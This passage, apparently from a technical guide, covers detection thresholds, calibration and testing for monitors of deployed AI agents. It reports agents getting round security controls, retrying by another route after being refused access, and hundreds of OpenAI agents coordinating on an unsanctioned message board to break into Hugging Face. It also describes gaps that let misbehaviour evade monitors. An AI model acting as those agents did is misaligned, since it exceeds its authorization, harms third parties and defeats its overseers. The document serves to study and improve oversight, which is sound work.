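A strict threshold catches the jump almost as well as a looser one but is nearly useless against the smaller rise. If the three extra calls a minute are someone copying customer records, an alarm set at 13 calls goes off after about 24 records have been copied, on average, and an alarm set at 20 calls goes off after about 2,800.

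A different statistic can improve the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed. JMP compares checking each reading separately with a CUSUM that has a slack of half a standard deviation and a limit of five. The CUSUM gives one false alarm in 465 readings instead of one in 370, and it detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings instead of 44. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.6 readings instead of 2.0.

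Those figures are for normally distributed readings, so they are only a guide for call counts. For Poisson counts, *Poisson EWMA Control Charts* (1998) has graphs for finding the upper limit of a weighted average that gives the run length the user wants.

### AWS's two- and three-sigma levels

AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alarm at three for measures of an agent's cost, including how often it calls tools. For the support agent's one-minute counts, this sets the warning at 11 calls and the critical alarm at 14. One agent would produce about 61 false warnings and five false critical alarms a day. A thousand agents would produce about 5,200 false critical alarms a day.

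Hourly counts make these levels more manageable. Each agent would produce a false warning about every 40 hours and a false critical alarm about every 23 days. For 1,000 agents, that is still around 600 false warnings and 43 false critical alarms a day. If 2.4 agent-hours a day were really bad and the monitor detected all of them, only about 5% of the critical alarms would be true.

The levels are reasonable for their original purpose of catching runaway loops and rising bills, which are probably much more common than attacks, and a mistaken cost alert does little harm. The Amazon service that AWS recommends also adjusts the expected range for daily patterns and trends, which removes some of the ordinary variation. But three standard deviations is too low for a large group of agents and a rare kind of misuse. AWS's separate suggestion for a sudden surge in tool calls, three times the normal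 rate, works better. In a one-minute window that is 18 calls, which the support agent reaches by chance once in 12 days.

### Starting from the alarms staff can investigate

The operator can avoid this problem by deciding how many alarms the staff can investigate and calculating the threshold from that, rather than choosing a number of standard deviations and waiting to see how many alarms arrive.

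Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural monitoring, surveyed 525 security professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees, according to the technology news site IT Brew. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that just over half said their organizations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. At four hours each, one person can handle two a day. The question covered every kind of anomaly, though, not only those involving AI agents.

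Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider monitoring. A vendor has an interest in such findings, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% said their organizations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software identities than by people, yet 76% kept baselines for users' sign-ins and only about half kept them for AI agents. The survey is better evidence of what security staff find difficult than of how well they monitor agents.

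Suppose the company with 1,000 support agents can investigate 20 alarms a day. If each alarm took four hours, this would require ten people, so the company would need a quick first check that closes most cases. The agents produce 1.44 million one-minute windows a day, so 20 false alarms a day would be a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. An alarm at 19 calls would produce 25 false alarms a day, which is too many. An alarm at 20 calls would produce about seven, leaving room for 13 from longer windows and other features. The company can then use the longer windows to look for the slow copying that the 20-call threshold takes 16 hours to detect.

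In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also fix the budget for false alarms first, then look for the monitor that detects the most misuse within it. They don't use the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and detection rate, because it depends on how common misuse is in the test data. Their budget of 10% of harmless conversations is suitable for comparing monitors but would be far too high for a large service, since 24,000 harmless conversations a day would produce up to 2,400 false alarms.

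### Calibrating on clean logs

The Poisson model gives a first estimate, but the operator should set the threshold using real logs. These need to be clean logs that were not used to learn the baseline, otherwise the monitor will seem to fit normal behaviour better than it does. As with a baseline, bad windows in these logs would make the monitor miss similar behaviour later.

The operator first chooses the unit that staff would investigate as one case, such as a conversation or one agent's working day. The operator then runs the monitor over each unit and records the unit's highest score. Using the highest score accounts for the number of checks and any overlap between windows. Finally, the operator sets the threshold to the lowest value at which no more than the allowed share of clean units raise an alarm.

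Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a correction for the limited amount of data. If k of n clean units would set off the alarm, their rule accepts the threshold only when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 199 clean conversations and a target of 1%, the threshold may flag one of them but not two. The rule keeps the rate within the target on average over possible sets of calibration data.

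Schirmer and colleagues tested this on solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target, and the monitor flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complicated method. Calibration could not make up for a poor score. The monitor found nearly all harmful output when its score came from a model trained to detect such output, but less than 80% in a test with a general safety model.

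A stricter standard is to be 95% confident that the true rate is within the target. Gao calculates that this takes at least 59 independent clean units for a target of 5%, even if the threshold flags none of them. The same calculation gives the earlier rule of 3 / n for rare events, and for the target of 0.009% it requires about 33,000 units. A thousand agents produce that many hourly windows in a day and a half, but those windows are not independent, because a busy afternoon affects all the agents at once, so the logs need to cover many different days.

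#### When calibration does not carry over

The false-alarm rate in use can miss its target even with enough clean data. In one of Gao's tests, on agents facing hidden malicious instructions, 100 clean cases were enough to set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new cases was between 18.7% and 20.0%. The thresholds were correct for the cases used to set them, and the new cases differed from those.

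A coarse score can cause the opposite problem. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports 48 test runs of a monitor that sorted an agent's progress into risk levels, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. In 25 of the runs, the monitor never raised an alarm. Successful tasks had reached the highest risk level so often during calibration that raising an alarm at that level would have exceeded the 10% limit. The support agent's refusal count has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its threshold can be set at two refusals or three but nowhere in between.

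Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran into several of these problems when he tested three language models in conversations of 100 turns. At each turn, the model had to track information such as the stock in several warehouses and answer a question about it. The monitor averaged measures of the model's answers, including accuracy and logical coherence, over a window of 20 turns. Şenol set the thresholds on conversations whose difficulty didn't change, aiming for an alarm in at most 5% of them.

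Those conversations were not normal, because the models' accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within 20 turns or so as the conversation history grew, even though the questions got no harder. The calibration data already contained this failure, so most versions of the monitor had no threshold on accuracy that met the 5% target.

Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state prevented the collapse. Şenol could then test whether rules developed on GPT-4o-mini worked on the other two models. A rule based on coherence detected 11 of 18 changes in difficulty for Llama-3 70B and 16 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. It also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 conversations without a change for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma, far above the 5% target. An operator who changes an agent's model should therefore recalibrate the threshold as well as the baseline.

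The study also shows that one short record can reliably reveal only large changes at a low false-alarm rate. After the first change in difficulty, the monitor could check 67 turns. Şenol calculated that if these checks share a total false-alarm rate of 5%, one conversation can reliably reveal only a fall in accuracy of at least 0.38 from a starting level of 0.8. The changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. Combining 18 conversations reduces the smallest detectable fall to 0.09.

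Combining copies of the support agent would help in the same way if a faulty update changed all of them. But it would hide a single misbehaving copy, as happened when five copies shared a credential.

Seeing no false alarms in a few tests is only weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. By the same calculation as for rare events, at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 22% after 12 clean records without a false alarm, and 78% after two. Some of Şenol's combined tests had only two clean records, so he could not confirm that they met the 5% target.

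### Grouping alarms and choosing a response

One cause can trigger alarms for many agents, so grouping each agent's run of alarms into a single case is not enough. A product recall, for example, might raise the call count of all 1,000 support agents on the same morning. The operator can combine these alarms into one case by looking for the same change across agents. The operator should also calculate precision over cases rather than alarms, since a hundred alarms from one real incident would otherwise make the monitor look much better than it is.

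The monitor can also wait for more evidence before involving anyone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals, because acting on every one is expensive when intruders are rare. A simple version for agents is to require alarms in two consecutive hourly windows. Suppose 2.4 bad episodes begin each day and last at least two hours, and the detection and false-alarm rates for each window are still 90% and 1%. If the windows are independent, the monitor detects 81% of the episodes and produces 2.4 false pairs of alarms a day, so its precision rises to about 45%.

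Real windows are rarely that independent. If a false alarm has a 20% chance of being followed by another in the next hour, perhaps because customers are having a busy afternoon, there will be 48 false pairs a day and precision will be only 4%. The operator can measure this probability in the clean logs before relying on the second alarm. Waiting for the second alarm also gives an attacker another hour to act.

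An alarm with low precision can still be useful if the response is cheap. Let B be the loss that a response prevents when the alarm is true, and C its cost when the alarm is false. Responding is worthwhile on average if

precision > C / (B + C)

If pausing the support agent for ten minutes costs $20 in lost work and would prevent a $500 loss, pausing is worthwhile only if the alarm's precision exceeds 3.8%. An automatic check of the agent's recent refunds that costs $1 and prevents the same loss is worthwhile above 0.2%. At a precision of 0.9%, the operator should run the check but not pause the agent.

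*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a detector of agents that wrongly report success. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The paper therefore recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not to act on its own. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common the failure is. The figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If the failure affected one run in 10,000, and the detector caught the same share of failures and wrongly flagged the same share of other runs, only about one alarm in 750 would be true.

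The response to an alarm can depend on its severity. A weak alarm might add an entry to a daily report, a stronger one might start an automatic check, and the strongest might pause the tools that can make changes until someone has reviewed the case. AWS recommends preparing instructions for each kind of anomaly that list the searches to run, the likely causes and the first steps to limit the damage. It also recommends sending problems with an agent's behaviour to the team that built it, and problems with the underlying computers to the operations team.

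## Testing a monitor before relying on it

An operator can use clean logs to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not how well it detects misbehaviour, because the logs contain none. For a full test, the operator holds back some clean logs, inserts known faults into copies of them, replays past incidents, and then runs the monitor on live traffic without acting on its alarms. The results should include the detection rate, the number of false alarms per agent-day (one agent working for one day) and the detection delay.

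### Holding back clean logs

The test logs must be separate from the logs used to learn the baseline and set the threshold. Picking windows at random doesn't ensure this, because heavily overlapping windows are nearly identical, and a random split puts some in the test set and others in the rest of the data. Holding back whole days is safer. With four weeks of logs, the operator could use two for the baseline, one for the threshold and one for the test.

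Tasks can leak in the same way. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks. One detector received only the tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each result. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random attacked session above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.90 when the sessions were split randomly into training and test data, but only 0.64 when the test tasks were absent from the training data. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector had apparently learned to recognize tasks rather than attacks. A detector that read the text of the arguments and results fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89. Even 0.89 may be too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the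 detector may have partly recognized that model's style.

For the support agent, the operator could hold back every request of one kind for testing, such as all conversations about returns. The amount of test data needed depends on the claim the operator wants to make. By the 3 / n rule, the operator needs 300 independent agent-days without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one in 100 agent-days.

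### Inserting known faults

Next, the operator copies the held-back logs and adds faults of several sizes and durations to the copies. The table shows the share of faults that an alarm at 20 calls would detect in the Poisson model, using separate one-minute windows and the support agent's normal rate of six calls a minute.

| Fault | Lasts 1 minute | Lasts 15 minutes | Lasts 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
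| 3 extra calls a minute | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 6 extra calls a minute | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| 24 extra calls a minute | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Testing only the largest fault would make the monitor look nearly perfect. Inserting each fault 100 times, at random times of day, is enough to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about six percentage points.

The faults should also include a run of refusals, an unfamiliar tool, a fall in the number of cases passed to a person, and the address error. A monitor that counts calls will miss the address error, but including it documents that gap.

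Edited logs can't show how an agent would react to its own failures. A real agent might try another tool after a refusal, for example. To observe such reactions, the operator can run a copy of the agent in a test environment and give it a malicious instruction.

#### Faults made with a language model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used artificial faults on a much larger scale in *TrajAD*. They started with successful trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks, then changed one step in each and had a language model write the rest. Some changes made the task fail, some added pointless steps, and others made the agent continue when it should have stopped. This produced 31,742 faulty trajectories, which they paired with the originals.

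They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find the faults. It reached a precision of 82.9% and a recall (the share of faults detected) of 82.5%. It identified the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without the training. When they left the household tasks out of the training data, the model detected faults in those tasks almost as well, but it found the exact step in only 38% of cases instead of 53%.

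These data don't closely resemble a real deployment. Half of the trajectories are faulty, and the detector misjudges roughly one trajectory in six. If only one in 10,000 were faulty, nearly all its alarms would be false. A language model wrote the end of every faulty trajectory but not of the originals, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize that model's writing. The faults are also mostly mistakes and wasted effort rather than an agent doing something it shouldn't.

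*TraceAegis* tests a monitor that learns rules from an agent's past runs, using cases that are closer to misuse. The paper simulates two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests. For each agent, it collects 1,300 normal traces and creates 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain unfamiliar sequences of calls, for instance because a tool's result included malicious instructions. The other half have familiar sequences but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

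The system uses a language model to summarize and check its rules, and its results depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3, it reached a precision of 96.7% and a recall of 96.3% for the clinic agent. The same model without the rules had a recall of 77.7%. With the much smaller Gemma-3-27B, the system's precision was only 72.2%. For the purchasing agent, the system found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar ones, depending on the model. The address error is one of the familiar kind.

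The figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply that the system flagged about 3% of the clinic agent's normal traces. At that rate, a support agent with 100 conversations a day would trigger about three false alarms daily. Both simulated agents followed fixed workflows, with an average of five and nine calls in a normal trace. An agent with more varied work would produce many more harmless sequences that the rules did not cover.

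The researchers also tested the system on a technology company's own agent, which looks for security flaws in software. The system detected 132 of 140 (94%) planted disruptions to the agent's sequence of actions. The agent is real, but it too follows a fixed pattern of five stages, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate for this test.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the monitor receives the log of a past incident one entry at a time. The monitor should use the baseline from just before the incident, since a later one might include the misbehaviour. The replay gives an exact detection delay because the agent's actions are fixed, but it can't show what the agent would have done after the alarm. Running the task again can show this, but the agent may behave differently the second time.

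OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of this second kind. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model got round security controls, and then built a trajectory monitor that can pause a session. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions (actions contrary to what users or the company intended), and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity.

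This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of environments, detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. It acknowledges that the model might not repeat the same misaligned action, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the environments. Some of the improvement could therefore come from differences in the model's behaviour. Incidents like these had prompted the new design, so rerunning them provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

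The judgement of severity is also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model connected to its user's other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach those of other employees. An operator running a similar test should rate missed actions by both potential and actual harm.

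OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a problem.

### Running silently on live traffic

In a silent run, the monitor records its alarms on live traffic, and staff review them but pause agents only in an emergency. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this stage matters. It describes a system at Uber in which one language model screens employees' agent sessions and another investigates the suspicious ones. On a benchmark, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks.

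In real use, analysts labelled 49% of its alerts as false, 34% as true, and 17% as correct but harmless. Uber's own security testers had caused most of the harmless ones. Many of the false alerts came from complicated but legitimate work, such as analysing a large collection of code.

The two results are compatible. By the 3 / n rule, a system that raises no false alarms on 260 tasks could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%. Uber's system processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would produce at least 115 false alerts a day.

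Live use also showed that passwords and other credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared, because the software that collects the logs runs once an hour. Uber responded by adding a simple check that blocks credentials before the agent receives them.

A silent run can't measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, because nobody knows how much the traffic contains. If one window in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read an average of 10,000 random windows to find one. Staging faults during the run without telling the reviewers is more efficient. Uber's system detected a staged attack in an internal security exercise.

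The operator has to repeat the test after any important change. Li and colleagues rerun their benchmarks before changing a model or its instructions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that when a detector signals a lasting change in behaviour, the old calibration may no longer be valid.

### Reporting the three figures together

Suppose the company with 1,000 support agents tests four monitors on ten days of logs, which cover 240,000 agent-hours. Faults occur in one agent-hour out of 10,000, or 24 in total. Accuracy is the share of all agent-hours that a monitor classifies correctly.

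| Monitor | Accuracy | Bad hours detected | False alarms per agent-day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 99.990% | 0 of 24 | 0 | None detected |
| Strict and fast | 99.989% | 22 of 24 | 0.0024 | 5 minutes |
| Strict and slow | 99.989% | 22 of 24 | 0.0024 | 55 minutes |
| Loose and fast | 98.999% | 22 of 24 | 0.24 | 5 minutes |

The monitor that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy. The fast and slow strict monitors have the same accuracy, although an attacker could copy records for 50 minutes longer under the slow one. The loose monitor's accuracy is only one percentage point lower, but it would produce 240 false alarms a day across the company.

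A test can also overstate a monitor's detection rate if it counts every alarm in a faulty log as a detection, including alarms raised before the fault began. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a z-test on a rolling window of scores from language-model evaluations. The z-test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but it ran again after every new score and raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. On streams that did change, 16 of 60 supposed detections in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change. A method designed for repeated checking had a false-alarm rate of 3% and detected 97% of the changes in the first dataset.

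Şenol avoids this error by counting any alarm before a scheduled change as false, and counting a detection only if the alarm comes within 33 turns after the change. A test of an agent monitor needs a similar rule, with a time limit that depends on how quickly the fault does harm.

Average delay usually covers only the faults that the monitor detected. For the 15-minute faults with three extra calls a minute, the alarm at 20 calls detects only 2%, and its average delay on those is about eight minutes. If the fault continued indefinitely, the average delay would be 16 hours. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by setting its detectors to the same false-alarm rate. The detectors had to detect when a language model's answer started to include invented content. A CUSUM based on a trained model took 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 31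 for a simpler detector. The CUSUM's delay still covers only the cases it caught, so the detection rate has to be reported with it.

### StepShield and the timing of alarms

*StepShield* measures whether an alarm comes soon enough to be useful. The researchers collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour from security databases, public incident reports and their own observations of coding agents at work. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write 9,429 trajectories based on these patterns, some clean and some rogue. In a rogue trajectory, the agent departs from its authorized task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by stealing data, deleting files or giving itself extra permissions. Each rogue trajectory is labelled with the step at which the misbehaviour starts.

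The main measure is the early intervention rate:

early intervention rate = rogue trajectories flagged in time / rogue trajectories flagged at all

An alarm counts as in time if it comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. If the agent begins copying passwords at step 8, an alarm at any step from 8 to 11 counts. An alarm at step 6 doesn't count because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

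The measure excludes rogue trajectories that the detector never flags. Multiplying it by the detection rate gives the share of all rogue trajectories flagged in time, shown in the table's last column. The results come from 108 rogue and 108 clean trajectories, based on patterns the researchers had not used to develop the detectors.

| Detector | Method | Rogue flagged | Clean flagged | Early intervention rate | All rogue flagged in time |
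|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| ConstraintGuard | 23 categories of rules | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| LLMJudge | GPT-4.1-mini reads each step | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| HybridGuard | StaticGuard, then LLMJudge if unclear | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |

StaticGuard detects most rogue trajectories, but it also flags most clean ones. Its alarms come five steps too early on average, and its early intervention rate is no better than the 0.24 that random timing would give. HybridGuard costs about three quarters less than running the language model on every step, but it still raises many of StaticGuard's premature alarms.

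LLMJudge did best by a wide margin. Its early intervention rate was perfect for destructive actions, attacks through software suppliers and misuse of computing power, but 0.78 for stolen data and 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions. Each category had only about 18 rogue trajectories. Other models made different trade-offs. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, flagged only 0.9% of clean trajectories and had an early intervention rate of 0.97, but it missed 12% of the rogue ones. All these judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

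#### Longer trajectories

The researchers also compared trajectories of different lengths, using a larger set of 639 rogue and 639 clean trajectories. The last column of the table gives calculated values for a hypothetical monitor that raises an alarm only at the final step. The calculation assumes, in line with the researchers' description, that all lengths from 3 to 20 steps are equally common and that the misbehaviour is equally likely to start at any step except the first and last.

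| Length | LLMJudge | HybridGuard | StaticGuard | ConstraintGuard | Alarm at the final step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 steps | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 9–14 steps | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 15–20 steps | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Every detector's rate falls as the trajectories get longer, but the imaginary monitor's rate falls more steeply, although it does the same thing every time. In a short trajectory, the final step is often within three steps of the start of the misbehaviour, so even an alarm at the final step counts as early. The decline may therefore come partly from the measure rather than from difficulty in judging longer trajectories.

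No trajectory has more than 20 steps. The support agent makes that many calls in just over three minutes, and a coding agent may make hundreds on one task. The results don't measure how any of the detectors would perform on tasks that long.

#### How much history a judge should read

On the same larger set, the researchers varied how many earlier steps LLMJudge received.

| Steps in view | Early intervention rate | Rogue trajectories flagged | Time per check |
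|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 | 58% | 0.51 seconds |
| Current and 3 earlier | 0.56 | 60% | 0.62 seconds |
| Current and 5 earlier | 0.59 | 62% | 0.71 seconds |
| Current and all earlier | 0.55 | 60% | 0.85 seconds |

The researchers conclude that reading five earlier steps is best because older ones distract the judge. The evidence for this is weak, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.025 and the difference between 0.59 and 0.55 could be chance. The evidence that reading some history helps is a little stronger. The judge also had at most 19 earlier steps to read, so little can be learned from the test about monitoring an agent that has been working for hours, where an important instruction or warning may be hundreds of steps back.

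The choice of test set affected the results more than the amount of history did. With five earlier steps, LLMJudge flagged 36% of clean trajectories in the larger set and 6% in the smaller one, and its early intervention rates were 0.59 and 0.89 respectively. The researchers trust the smaller set more because its patterns were new. An operator with a different agent can't assume either set of figures will apply.

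### The missing test

Most of these results are for monitors that use a language model to read what the agent did, including LLMJudge, the detector in *TrajAD*, Uber's system and OpenAI's trajectory monitor. *TraceAegis* combines a language model with learned rules, and StaticGuard and ConstraintGuard use fixed rules without a baseline. We can't infer from these systems' detection rates how well a count of tool calls or refusals would work.

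Şenol and *Who Drifted* tested statistical windows on conversations and evaluation scores rather than on agents' actions. Modgil replayed the actions from 20 coding runs and measured how their timing affected the alarm, but the replays had no set of known faults for it to detect.

There is no public test of a statistical sliding window on long logs from real agents, with known faults at known times and enough clean data to measure a low false-alarm rate. Such a test should also run a language-model judge on the same logs, set both monitors to the same number of false alarms per agent-day, and compare their detection rates and delays. A company with 1,000 agents collects 7,000 agent-days of logs in a week, so it could test its own agents this way without waiting for a public test.

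## Behaviour that a per-agent window misses

A monitor can detect every fault that an operator inserts into its test logs and still miss serious misbehaviour, because some misbehaviour barely changes any one agent's numbers. In an October 2026 article in The Indian Express, Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, listed four kinds that current monitors tend to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination visible only across a group, agents that edit their own logs, and permitted tools used for a purpose nobody intended, as in the address error. A sliding window can also miss a single harmful act, or misconduct that has been part of the baseline from the start.

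### Slow change

Suppose the support agent's calls grow by 2% a day. After 90 days, it makes almost six times as many calls as at the start (1.02⁹⁰ ≈ 5.9). If the operator renews the baseline every day, the monitor compares each hourly window with the day before, when the agent made only slightly fewer calls:

z = 0.02 × √360 ≈ 0.4

No usable threshold is that low. The table shows the average z-score of an hourly window with three baselines. The 30-day baseline uses the mean and standard deviation of the hourly counts from the previous 30 days.

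| Day | Calls an hour | z against the day before | z against the last 30 days | z against a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 367 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 414 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 457 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 652 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| 90 | 2,140 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 94 |

With a fixed baseline, the average score passes the limit of 2.5 on day 7. Scores from ordinary hours also pass it by chance about once every six days, so the first alarm is weak evidence. But by day 10, more than nine in ten hours are above the limit, which is too many to be chance.

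The 30-day baseline gives the operator only a brief warning. Around day 12 the average score is close to the limit, so many hourly scores exceed it. The score then falls because the growth also increases the baseline's standard deviation. By day 90, fewer than one hour in 1,000 sets off the alarm, compared with about seven in 1,000 before the growth began. An operator who dismissed the alarms in the second week would receive few others.

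But a fixed baseline also flags healthy business growth. The operator can often tell whether that growth explains the extra calls by dividing the number of calls by the amount of work. If the number of conversations has also risen sixfold, calls per conversation haven't changed. Otherwise, the extra calls need another explanation. A CUSUM can detect the rise in calls sooner, but it also works best with a fixed mean.

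An agent's access can also grow slowly. Arora describes agents that gain access to more tools and systems over time, without anyone reconsidering whether their original task requires it. Suppose someone adds one tool a month to the support agent's original three. Each tool triggers a new-tool alarm, and the operator closes it because a manager approved the tool. After a year the agent has fifteen tools, and nobody has compared them with the original three. A program can make that comparison in seconds, but people then have to spend time deciding which permissions the agent still needs, and removing one by mistake interrupts work.

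### A single harmful act

Suppose the company gives the support agent a tool for deleting duplicate customer accounts, and the agent deletes an account that isn't a duplicate. This adds one call to the log, just as a correct deletion would. The z-score rises by 1 / 2.45, or 0.4, in a one-minute window and by 0.05 in an hourly one. Counting only deletions helps a little, but if the agent correctly deletes 20 accounts a day, one more raises the daily z-score by only 0.2.

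Even a perfect detector that reads the log would be too late, as with the database command in Microsoft's example. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, gives a similar example in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026). During a controlled cybersecurity test, a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognized the mistake and stopped.

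A quick alarm is more useful when the harm is ongoing. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. An alarm after five minutes would have prevented most of that exposure, but it would not undo harm that was already complete, such as the deletion of an account.

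Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they run, as in Microsoft's toolkit. Assaraf's company compares each proposed call with the agent's identity, the target and the current authorization. It might allow a request to read data, hold a request to change data for approval, and block a destructive one. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials, so it can't simply bypass the check. Assaraf has a commercial interest in such controls, but his test for them, that a blocked action must have no effect outside the agent, is sensible.

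#### What checking first costs

In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of NormCyber, recommends human approval for anything irreversible, including deletions, payments, changes to access rights and external communications. Approving 20 deletions a day is manageable, but every reply to a customer is an external communication, and the support agent sends about two a minute. At 30 seconds per check, that one agent would keep a reviewer busy all the time. The company would therefore have to reserve human approval for the rare actions that could do the most damage.

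A second AI model can check more actions than a person can. According to The Indian Express, the research organization METR has described a monitor that reviews each proposed action before it runs. If the action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the agent's test and refers the case to a person. METR noted that this could fail if a harmful action falls outside the monitor's criteria or never reaches the monitor, if the monitor misses it, or if the reviewer wrongly clears it.

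These checks also cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that checking a model's output in real time can add more than 20% to the cost of running it. They also report that the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or make transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, so the number of actions that need checking is probably rising too.

Sometimes the log contains a warning just before the harmful act. Arora discusses an OpenAI agent that accessed the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent's task was to compile publicly available data on medical spending, and when it was refused access by one route, it tried another. He argues that a monitor should treat this sequence as a warning sign. A rule for it would need only one refusal, whereas the support agent's alarm needs three. But honest agents also look for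 another route when one fails, so the rule would produce false alarms. It would be most useful if it held the second attempt for approval, since an alarm raised after the attempt succeeds would come too late to prevent the access.

### Small changes in many agents

Suppose 700 support agents each make 0.2 standard deviations more calls than usual in the same hour. That is about four extra calls on top of 360, which nobody would notice in one agent's record. If the agents are independent, adding their counts together multiplies the excess by 700 but the standard deviation by only √700:

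z = 0.2 × √700 ≈ 5.3

This result depends on having the right agents in the group. If only k of n agents change, each by s standard deviations, then

z = s × k / √n

With 70 of the 700 agents involved, z falls to 0.5.

The result also depends on the agents being independent. If the counts of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because a busy afternoon affects them all, then

z = s√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

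A correlation of 0.01 reduces the pooled score from 5.3 to 1.9. Adding more agents hardly helps, since the score cannot exceed s / √ρ, which is 2.0 here. To detect the change, the operator would first have to remove the shared variation, for instance by measuring calls per conversation. A pooled alarm also doesn't identify the agents responsible.

In experiments reported in *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026), monitoring each agent separately became less likely to catch any of the attackers as more of them worked together.

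#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports published on the same day describe the agents' behaviour in detail: METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI's own technical report.

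OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all obtained software from one shared internal service. On 8 July, some of them discovered that they could use the service to leave messages for each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in.

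The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and to some private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

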